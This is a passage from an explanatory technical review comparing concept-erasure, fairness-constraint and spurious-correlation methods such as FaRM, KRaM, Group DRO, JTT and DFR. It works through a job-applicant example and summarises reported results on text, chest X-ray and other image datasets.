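In experiments, erasure usually narrows both gaps and lowers accuracy. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) tests a method that reshapes each group's representations until the groups share roughly the same distribution. It compares this method with others, including FaRM and KRaM, on biographies with gender as the concept and tweets with race as the concept. The true-positive-rate gap here is a root mean square over classes, which gives large gaps extra weight.

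| Dataset | Erasure method | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | None | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| Bias in Bios | FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 0.314 |
| Bias in Bios | KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
| Bias in Bios | MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| Tweets | None | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| Tweets | FaRM | 73.3% | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| Tweets | KRaM | 73.1% | 0.084 | 0.006 |
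| Tweets | MUtE | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

On the tweets, KRaM removed almost all of the parity gap but only about half of the true-positive-rate gap. On the biographies, MUtE kept far more accuracy than the other methods but removed only about a third of the parity gap. Predictions independent of gender would have a parity gap close to zero, so MUtE's predictions must still have carried information about gender.

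Saillenfest also tried a milder approach that kept the original representations and added an artificial copy of each training example with the concept changed. On the tweets, this reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.155 to 0.109 and the parity gap from 0.268 to 0.154, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On the biographies, it reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.171 to 0.105 and the parity gap from 0.568 to 0.470, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

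Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator also reduced both gaps when they erased race from representations of tweets and then predicted sentiment. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares Obliviator with the autoencoder on the same task, using BERT's representations. At a parity gap of about 0.03, sentiment accuracy was about 69% for the autoencoder, 67% for Obliviator with sentiment labels and 60% for Obliviator without them. At a true-positive-rate gap of about 0.04, the autoencoder reached about 70%. Obliviator without labels barely reached 60%, and the version with labels never got the gap that low.

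About 54.6% of the tweets are happy, so a useless classifier that called every tweet happy would be 54.6% accurate and have no gap on either measure. Obliviator without labels is 60% accurate, only about five points better.

Researchers who develop these methods do not present them as a complete solution. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* warns that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. Saillenfest adds that erasing one attribute may lead a classifier to rely on unprotected proxies and worsen its treatment of intersecting groups. The loss of accuracy from erasure can also do harm in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

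### Levelling down

A gap can shrink because a classifier has become worse for one group, which critics call levelling down. The classifier in the first section accepted 95% of suited men and 60% of suited women. Accepting 35 more suited women would close this gap in true positive rates and raise accuracy from 88% to 91.5%. Rejecting 140 more suited men would also close it, but accuracy would fall to 74% and no woman would be better off.

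The parity gap has the same weakness. Accepting the best 20% of each group and accepting the best 80% both give parity and 70% accuracy. Compared with the perfect classifier, the 20% rule turns away 300 suited men and helps nobody, while the 80% rule gives jobs to 300 more women.

KRaM's results on the biographies show that a smaller gap between men and women can come with much lower accuracy. The gap in true-positive rates fell by two-thirds, but accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.2%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women, so it must have fallen by at least 28.8 points for one of them. Accuracy for the other could have risen, but it probably fell for both, because the remaining gap in true-positive rates was so small.

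### Do bias scores on representations predict biased decisions?

Testing the decisions of every application takes work, so researchers often calculate a bias score from the representation instead. The best-known score for word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The score is the average of s over one set of words, such as career words, minus its average over another, such as family words, divided by the standard deviation of s. A high score means career words lie closer to male words and family words closer to female ones.

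Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether this score predicts bias in applications. They made word embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured gaps in precision and recall. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the correlation was absent or negative in most conditions and moderately high in a handful.

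A debiasing method can improve a bias score while leaving most of the bias in place. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that word vectors still clustered by gender after debiasing. Removing a gender direction may leave *nurse* no closer to *she* than to *he*, but the nearest neighbours of *nurse* can still be other words that people associate with women, and a classifier can use that pattern.

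Another explanation is that the score and the application may measure different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that a WEAT score about mathematics and the arts does not necessarily predict errors about doctors and secretaries. When they repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application's data, the correlation was moderate to high for some application measures but still weak or absent for others. Mismatched word lists therefore explain some of the earlier result.

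Studies of language models have found similar results. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, compared seven models, each with and without three kinds of debiasing, and found only weak correlations between a model's bias scores and its bias in applications. When trained on a new task, the debiased models relearned biases from both the texts and the labels people had given those texts.

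Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found that one debiasing method greatly improved one bias score and worsened another, while a second method did the reverse. None of the methods consistently changed bias in applications when used alone.

### When a new last layer brings the bias back

Orgad and colleagues instead changed the training data to make a classifier fairer, then checked how its representation had changed. The classifier was a RoBERTa model that predicted occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. They used a compression score to measure how easily a probe could extract gender, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. They measured bias in the predictions by correlating each occupation's true-positive-rate gap with its share of women.

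| Training data | Compression | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gendered words and names deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Deleting gendered words made gender much harder to extract but hardly changed the correlation in the predictions. Dropping examples until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women cut the correlation by more than half, but gender remained almost as easy to extract as before. When Orgad and colleagues then retrained the last layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

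The last layer had apparently stopped using gender, although the representation still contained it. In this experiment, compression predicted the current classifier's behavior poorly and that of a retrained one better. Refitting the last layer after LEACE also widened the true-positive-rate gap on the same biographies.

On the pronoun task, Orgad and colleagues found that compression correlated strongly with bias in the application. So a probe can be informative, but how informative depends on the task.

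### Newer tests

More recent work gives more support for changing a model's internal associations. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measures bias the same way in the pretrained model and in the application, and finds that bias can carry over from the model to the application.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models on datasets about credit, employment and income. In most settings, the decisions became fairer without a significant loss of accuracy. The team had selected the classifiers for accuracy alone, so the gains did not come from picking the version that looked fairest. But their method balances associations with gender rather than trying to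 remove gender, so its success is only indirect evidence that removing a concept makes decisions fairer.

A model can also make a strong association that leaves its decisions almost unchanged. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight language models Chilean surnames and had them divide 100 points between levels of social status. The models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. For five of the eight models, any difference in scores was within a tenth of a standard deviation.

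Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but almost no difference in its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but was the only model with a detectable, though small, preference for elite names. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real link. The association score was also based on the models' answers, not their internal representations.

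Together, these studies suggest that changing representations can make decisions fairer, but they don't support inferring from a better bias score that decisions have become fairer.

### Constraining the decisions instead

A developer who wants to reduce a particular gap can constrain the decisions instead of changing the representation. They can add a penalty for the gap to the training loss, or train the classifier as usual and then set a different acceptance threshold for each group. Arzaghi and colleagues describe threshold adjustment as widely used in classical machine learning, citing Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016).

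Suppose the employer lowers the threshold for women until 95% of suited women pass, the same rate as for suited men. This accepts 35 more suited women and, say, 60 more unsuited ones. The true-positive-rate gap falls from 0.35 to zero, and accuracy falls from 88% to 85.5%. The parity gap falls from 0.68 to 0.49, but this rule does not require it to close.

If the available information is good enough, a classifier can be constrained to have equal true-positive rates across groups without reducing accuracy, whereas complete erasure would still cap accuracy at 70% for these applicants.

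Separate thresholds require the employer to know each applicant's gender when making the decision, and the law may forbid treating applicants differently because of it. A penalty during training avoids this at decision time, but the training data still needs gender labels. A constraint on true-positive rates also leaves out any suited women whom managers wrongly marked as unsuited.

Constraints do not prevent levelling down, because rejecting additional suited men would satisfy the same rule. They also do not resolve the conflict between fairness measures, so someone still has to decide which gap matters. Equal overall rates for men and women can also hide large gaps affecting smaller groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity.

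Finally, a constraint applies only to the decision the developer set it for. The representation still contains information about gender, and another team could use it to build a classifier with a large gap. If the representation were fully independent of gender, every classifier built on it alone would have parity in the same population, including classifiers for unplanned tasks.

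## When does removing a concept help on new data?

Whether removing a concept makes a classifier more accurate on new data depends on how much the link between concept and label changes. The first section's classifier for job applicants, which partly uses gender, is right for 95% of the applicants who fit the usual link between gender and suitability and for 60% of those who don't. If those two rates stay the same in a new pool of applicants, its accuracy depends only on κ, the share who fit the link:

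accuracy = 0.95κ + 0.60(1 − κ) = 0.60 + 0.35κ

A clean classifier that is right for 80% of every group scores 80% whatever κ is.

| New pool | κ | Classifier that uses gender | Clean classifier | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation | 0.8 | 88% | 80% | −8 points |
| No correlation | 0.5 | 77.5% | 80% | +2.5 points |
| Reversed correlation | 0.2 | 67% | 80% | +13 points |

The two classifiers are equally accurate when κ is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. Removing the concept improves accuracy only if most of the correlation disappears, but the correlation does not have to reverse.

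This assumes that removal produces a clean classifier. If removal also damages task features and leaves accuracy at 70% in every group, the break-even point falls to 0.29, so removal helps only if the correlation reverses. At 60% in every group, removal never helps.

Accuracy rises linearly with κ, so an employer who is unsure about future applicants only needs to estimate the average κ. If κ is equally likely to stay at 0.8 or fall to 0.2, the average is 0.5, and removing the concept raises expected accuracy by 2.5 points.

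### How often does the link change that much?

Discarding information that merely correlates with the label has often made classifiers less accurate on new populations. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared two kinds of classifier on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. One kind used only the features that almost certainly help cause the outcome, and the other used all the available features. For diabetes, the causes included education and past smoking, while the full set also included high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely.

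In all 16 tasks, classifiers that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, on both the original population and the new one. In simulations, using only causal features gave higher accuracy only when the population changed a lot. Keeping only causal features is more drastic than removing one concept, since the diabetes classifier lost 21 of its 25 features. But the results show that a feature can help prediction on a new population without causing the outcome.

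*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the result is unsurprising because the non-causal features in these datasets predicted the outcome about equally well in each population, while the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome changed. In the applicant example, this corresponds to κ staying well above the break-even point.

Many standard tests of generalisation may have the same limitation. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that standard training often achieves the best accuracy on these tests. On most of them, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on new data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If a shortcut were harmful on the new data, models that used it would do better on familiar data but worse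 on new data, so the pattern should not hold. They conclude that most of these tests cannot show the benefit of removing a spurious concept.

In the applicant example, when κ is 0.7 in the test pool, the classifier that uses gender scores 84.5% and still beats the clean one. Removing gender would look pointless on this test, even though the classifier that uses gender would score 13 points below the clean one if the correlation reversed.

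*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can also hide harm to part of the new data. Suppose κ is 0.8 for 900 new applicants and 0.2 for another 100. The classifier that uses gender is right for 85.9% of all 1,000 applicants, but for only 67% of the second group.

Even a reversed correlation does not guarantee a large benefit. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods for generalising to new hospitals, using clinical data with artificial shortcuts. The methods clearly beat standard training only when the shortcut was extremely strong in the training data and reversed in the test data, where standard training did worse than chance. They still did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

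### Irrelevant concepts and meaningful ones

Erasing a concept can only help if the label can be worked out without it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate concepts that have no bearing on the label from concepts that carry part of the meaning. They use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is how often the label would change if the feature changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
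- The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves a positive review positive. The background in Waterbirds is similar, because changing it from water to land doesn't change the type of bird.

Negation, by contrast, is often necessary for a contradiction, but it is not sufficient, since many sentences with *not* don't contradict anything. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". A reader could not tell whether the two sentences conflict without knowing whether the hypothesis contains *not*.

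In MultiNLI, negation correlates with contradiction partly because crowd workers tended to write contradictions by negating the premise, a habit that may not recur in other data. The correlation also comes from the meaning of negation words, so some of it will persist in other data. Erasing negation removes the part that persists along with the part caused by the workers' habit.

An artificial task from the same paper shows how much harm this can do. Each input is a list of symbols, and the label depends on whether the first two match and whether a particular symbol appears in the list.

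| First two identical? | Symbol present? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, the symbol has no correlation with the label. But a classifier that cannot detect the symbol can be at most 50% accurate, because half of the lists in each category it can still distinguish have label 1. A κ of 0.5 therefore does not prove that a concept is safe to erase. The word *not* often works similarly, reversing the effect of the words around it.

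Joshi and colleagues tested the erasure of two concepts on MultiNLI. The irrelevant concept was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to some hypotheses, and the meaningful one was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on data in which the concept and the label were independent, then applied INLP to erase the concept.

After about 300 rounds, INLP had removed much of the information about word overlap, and accuracy on the minority group had dropped sharply. Removing the punctuation had no significant effect on accuracy. The concept and label were uncorrelated in the training data, so the correlated task features described earlier are unlikely to explain the drop. A better probe would not prevent the drop, because the classifier needs the concept itself.

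A probe should therefore be able to find a meaningful concept in a good classifier. When the team balanced the training data, the punctuation became much harder to extract from the representation (its compression score fell from 47.6 to 10.2). The score for word overlap rose only from 3.5 to 3.6.

Meaningful concepts also make it harder to tell why a classifier fails on new data. RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap whose premise did not entail the hypothesis, but only 56.2% of similar pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passive sentences, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar, which removing the overlap concept would not fix.

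Irrelevant and meaningful concepts differ in degree. A film's title is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but it matters when the reviewer compares another film to *Titanic*. Measuring the two probabilities also takes a lot of work, because people have to judge how the label would change in edited examples.

### Three ways a dataset can be biased

Researchers have studied the same problem for sensitive concepts in medicine, where a correction that lowers accuracy can harm patients. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) analyses methods that make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute.

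They divide the input into features caused by the patient's condition, X_Z, and features caused by the sensitive attribute, X_A. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. With Y for the recorded diagnosis, they call a dataset unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

Anyone who has seen the lesion learns nothing more about the diagnosis from the skin colour. They identify three basic ways this can fail to hold.

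| Disparity | What differs between groups | Example from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the condition looks | Doctors diagnose one group later, so its disease looks more severe |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | The dataset contains a higher proportion of ill men than ill women |
| Annotation | How people label the condition | Hospitals apply different diagnostic practices to different groups |

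Among the applicants, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are suited to the job, which is a prevalence disparity. If past managers marked suited women as unsuited, there is also an annotation disparity.

A difference between groups may be legitimate. A disease can be more common in one group for physiological reasons, and a model that ignores this discards useful information. Jones and colleagues assume in their analysis that the disparities are spurious, but say that in practice a domain expert has to decide whether they are.

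### Why removal cannot help on the same kind of data

Jones and colleagues prove that removing a sensitive attribute cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if an ordinary representation would contain information about the attribute and the new one contains none. They call it harmless if, on the test data, the new representation contains as much information about the label as the whole input does.

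The proof has three steps:

1. An ideally trained model encodes the features that help predict the label and ignores the rest. If its representation contains sensitive information, that information must have helped, so the training data are biased.
2. A representation independent of the attribute can use only X_Z. The information in the whole input is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z), and the new representation can contain at most the first term. Removal is therefore harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
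3. If both sets of data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased in one case and unbiased in the other.

The first step doesn't account for a case from the first section, where a perfect measure of suitability is correlated with gender because a larger share of the men are suited. The data in that case count as unbiased, because gender adds no information about suitability once the measure is known.

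The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. If a representation without the concept kept all the information in the input about the label, an ideal model would need nothing else, so its own representation would not contain the concept and there would be nothing to remove.

A real model trained on too little data may pick up sensitive features that do not help it predict. Removing them could then improve accuracy even on data similar to the training data. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets. Their result concerns only accuracy, so a developer who wants demographic parity may still accept a loss of accuracy.

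### What happened with medical images

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye. Each model predicted whether a patient had a disease. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race and skin type, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training.

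They treated the original datasets as unbiased and created three biased versions of each by altering the data for half of the ill patients in one group. They made those patients' images less sharp to create a presentation disparity, deleted their data to create a prevalence disparity, and relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation disparity.

When the team trained and tested on the original data, adversarial training either lowered accuracy or left it roughly unchanged in both groups for all 11 combinations, which agrees with the proof.

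For classifiers trained on biased data and tested on the original data, the result depended on the kind of bias. Adversarial training helped most with presentation disparities, where it could raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group. It helped little with the other two kinds. With prevalence disparities, this was probably because the disease had become correlated with the group, so removing information about the group also removed some information about the disease.

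The result also depended on how easily a model could detect the attribute in the original images. Adversarial training did better where detection was easier, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the altered one. Where the attribute was hard to detect, accuracy fell substantially in both groups. Faint traces of age or sex may overlap with signs of disease, so that removing the traces damages those signs too. However, the easiest attributes to detect all came from chest X-rays and the hardest from skin and eye images, so other differences between these datasets may explain part of the pattern.

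The biases in this experiment were artificial. Jones and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone with unbiased data could train on them instead.

### Do fairness corrections carry over to other hospitals?

A correction that makes a model fair at one hospital may not make it fair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured how much more often a model missed disease in one group than in another (the gap in true-positive rates).

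On the Boston data, several methods reduced these gaps with little loss of overall performance. For an enlarged heart, standard training produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and some corrected models almost closed it.

Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The team examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung.

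Moving a model to a new hospital can open a gap between groups by raising its error rate more for one than for another. One model trained on Californian X-rays misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Which gaps between groups stay the same on new data depends on what has changed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions. The parity gap stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in the old and new data. Gaps in error rates stay the same if the inputs for each combination of group and true label have the same distribution in both.

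If only the numbers of suited men and women in the applicant pool change, the classifier that uses gender still accepts 95% of suited men and 60% of suited women, so its true-positive-rate gap remains 0.35. But its parity gap falls from 0.68 at κ = 0.8 to 0.35 at κ = 0.5 and 0.02 at κ = 0.2. At κ = 0.2, it accepts men and women almost equally often, although it is as biased against suited women as before.

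In real hospitals, several things usually change at once. Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on American patients, but by up to 12.86 points on Colombian patients. The patients' ages, the frequency of some skin conditions and the images all differed, so none of the requirements for the gap to stay the same were met.

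A correction can fail even when a model is moved between units of the same hospital. The same team trained a model on general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. Adjusting its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the hospital's cardiac units, where the gap had also been about 7 points, the same adjustment widened it to 11.4. This may be because the unadjusted model performed worst for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but favoured them in the cardiac units.

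Removing demographic information can still help on new data. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the training hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Adversarial training had the smallest average gap of the six training methods they tested.

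This finding is compatible with the less favourable results from Jones and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared gaps between groups, and only in models whose overall performance was close to the best from standard training, which excluded any model that removal had badly damaged. They also used chest X-rays, where demographic attributes are easy to detect and where adversarial training did best in Jones and colleagues' study.

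*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) suggests that it helps to know where the unwanted information comes from. It studies models that outline the heart in magnetic resonance scans and perform differently across ethnic groups. Showing the model more examples from the under-represented group narrowed the gap on scans from the original source but not elsewhere. Earlier work had traced most of the difference between the groups' scans to areas outside the heart. Cropping the images to the heart improved performance for both groups on scans from other sources. The area outside the heart could be removed because, like the background in Waterbirds, it was largely irrelevant to the task.

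Success on outside scans does not prove that a correction will last. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that such tests use past records, while patient populations can drift for years after a hospital starts using a model.

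## Do reweighting, retraining and edited examples work better?

Projection, exact erasure and adversarial training are all meant to change how the representation encodes a concept. Other methods change the weight of each training example, the data used to train the last layer, or the examples themselves. These methods are meant to make the concept useless for predicting the label during training, rather than to hide it from a probe.

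### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest of these methods is group balancing. Developers sort the training examples into groups by task label and concept value, then give every group the same total weight. Each of the 200 minority applicants counts four times as much as each of the other 800, and κ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the weighted data. When κ is 0.5, a clean classifier is more accurate than the one that partly uses gender, so training favours the clean one. Sampling minority examples more often has the same effect. Dropping examples from the larger groups does too, but here it would discard 600 of the 1,000 applicants.

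Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sets the weights by how badly the classifier is doing in each group. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds in the paper that introduced the dataset. It looks for the classifier that minimises

max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
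3. Update the classifier to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

If we use the applicants' error rates as losses and set η to 1, one round raises the weight of each minority group from 25% to 29% and lowers the weight of each remaining group from 25% to 21%.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data, as the standard Waterbirds classifier did, because there is then almost no training loss left to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n is the number of examples in the group, so the amount added for a group of 100 is twice that for a group of 400.

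Group balancing and Group DRO both need the concept value of every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a classifier's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a short time.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier with extra weight on the listed examples.

Suppose the first classifier makes the errors shown in the first section's table. The list of misclassified applicants then contains 80 minority applicants and 40 others, so two-thirds of it belongs to the minority group, but it omits 120 minority applicants. Counting each listed applicant five times lowers κ from 0.8 to 0.65. Counting each one sixteen times lowers it to 0.5, and any larger factor reverses the correlation. The developer can't tell from the list alone which factor to choose.

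### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, assumes that standard training has already taught the encoder the task features and that the last layer merely gives the concept too much weight. Developers train the whole network as usual, build a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group, and refit only the last layer on it. If the representation holds qualifications q and gender g, and the last layer computes q + 0.5g, refitting should bring the weight on g close to zero, although the encoder still outputs g.

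A balanced dataset can include only as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains, so the applicants would provide at most 400, with 100 from each group. Ideally, the encoder should not have been trained on these examples, because a network that has memorised them will make no errors on them for the last layer to correct.

### Adding edited copies

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training example with the concept changed and everything else, including the label, left the same. For example, each suited man gets a copy who is a suited woman, and each unsuited woman gets a copy who is an unsuited man. The 1,000 applicants become 2,000, with 500 in each of the four groups, and κ becomes exactly 0.5.

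Kumar and colleagues' causal definition of removal is a good reason to use this method, because each pair of examples trains the classifier on the comparison the definition relies on. The method also needs no probe, so it avoids the risk that a probe will identify task features as the concept.

Training on edited examples can fail when the edit leaves other clues to the concept in place. Suppose a copy changes the gender entry but leaves a hobby that is much more common among men. The hobby predicts suitability as well in the copies as in the originals, so the classifier can stop using the gender entry and use the hobby instead. Some concepts, such as negation, are also hard to edit because the edit may change the correct label, and someone would then have to label the new sentence.

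### Which labels each method needs

All of these methods need task labels. They differ in whether they need concept labels, and when.

| Method | Concept labels for training | Concept labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | For every example | Yes |
| Group DRO | For every example | Yes |
| JTT | None | Yes |
| DFR | For the balanced dataset only | Yes |
| Counterfactual augmentation | None, if an editor can change the concept without them | Usually |

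Tuning means choosing settings such as the strength of regularisation, the number of training rounds or JTT's extra weight. Developers who tune for average accuracy will tend to choose a classifier that uses the shortcut, so they need concept labels on at least some validation examples to measure accuracy in each group. When a method is described as needing "no group labels", this often means only that it needs none for training.

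### Do they beat simple balancing?

With enough minority examples, these methods clearly improve on standard training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Group DRO on four image datasets. The largest gain on photographs was on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 89.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 78.6%. But simple resampling came within two points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, reaching 87.4% on CelebA and 77.7% on Waterbirds.

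Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer a wider comparison. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group balancing | Group DRO | DFR | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | – |
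| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 77.5% | – |

Balancing beat Group DRO on three of the four datasets. Its lead on MetaShift is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the figures for Group DRO, DFR and JTT on the first two datasets come from other papers with their own set-ups. Even so, the more complex Group DRO has no clear advantage here over giving each group the same weight. JTT did worse than balancing on both datasets for which it has results, because it relies on guesses about which examples belong to the minority group.

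### With eight examples in a minority group

Most of these benchmarks include plenty of minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested methods with very few.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
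| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour tint, which differs by hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the first, the shortcut held for 98% of each class. In the second, it held for 98% of one class, while the other class was evenly split. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They used Follicles unchanged.

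For each of the nine datasets, they trained one network in the standard way and then tried to correct it with five methods. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested P-ClArC, which projects out a concept direction, and RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), adds edited images in four steps:

1. An image generator makes a small change to each image that flips the classifier's prediction.
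2. A teacher, who may be a human expert or another model, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, so the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The last layer trains on the enlarged dataset.

Averaging their results over the nine datasets gives these figures:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
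|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods beat standard training on average, but the two best-known methods improved accuracy averaged over groups the least. On the version of Squares with the shortcut in both classes, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.8% to 4.8%. The network had usually memorised the 32 images in DFR's balanced dataset, so refitting had almost no errors to correct. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images from each group, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before refitting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

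The comparison is somewhat unfair to both DFR and Group DRO. DFR had to reuse training images because Delzer and Bender did not want to give it extra data. They also applied Group DRO to a network that had already memorised its training set, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was a model trained on a balanced version of the data, which could already classify the rare cases. With a human expert as teacher, the results would depend on how well that person could judge thousands of edited images. Bender had also helped to devise CFKD.

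Edited examples did not always help either. On the version of Camelyon17 with the shortcut in one class, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong, though a pathologist might have been able to.

### Guessing the groups

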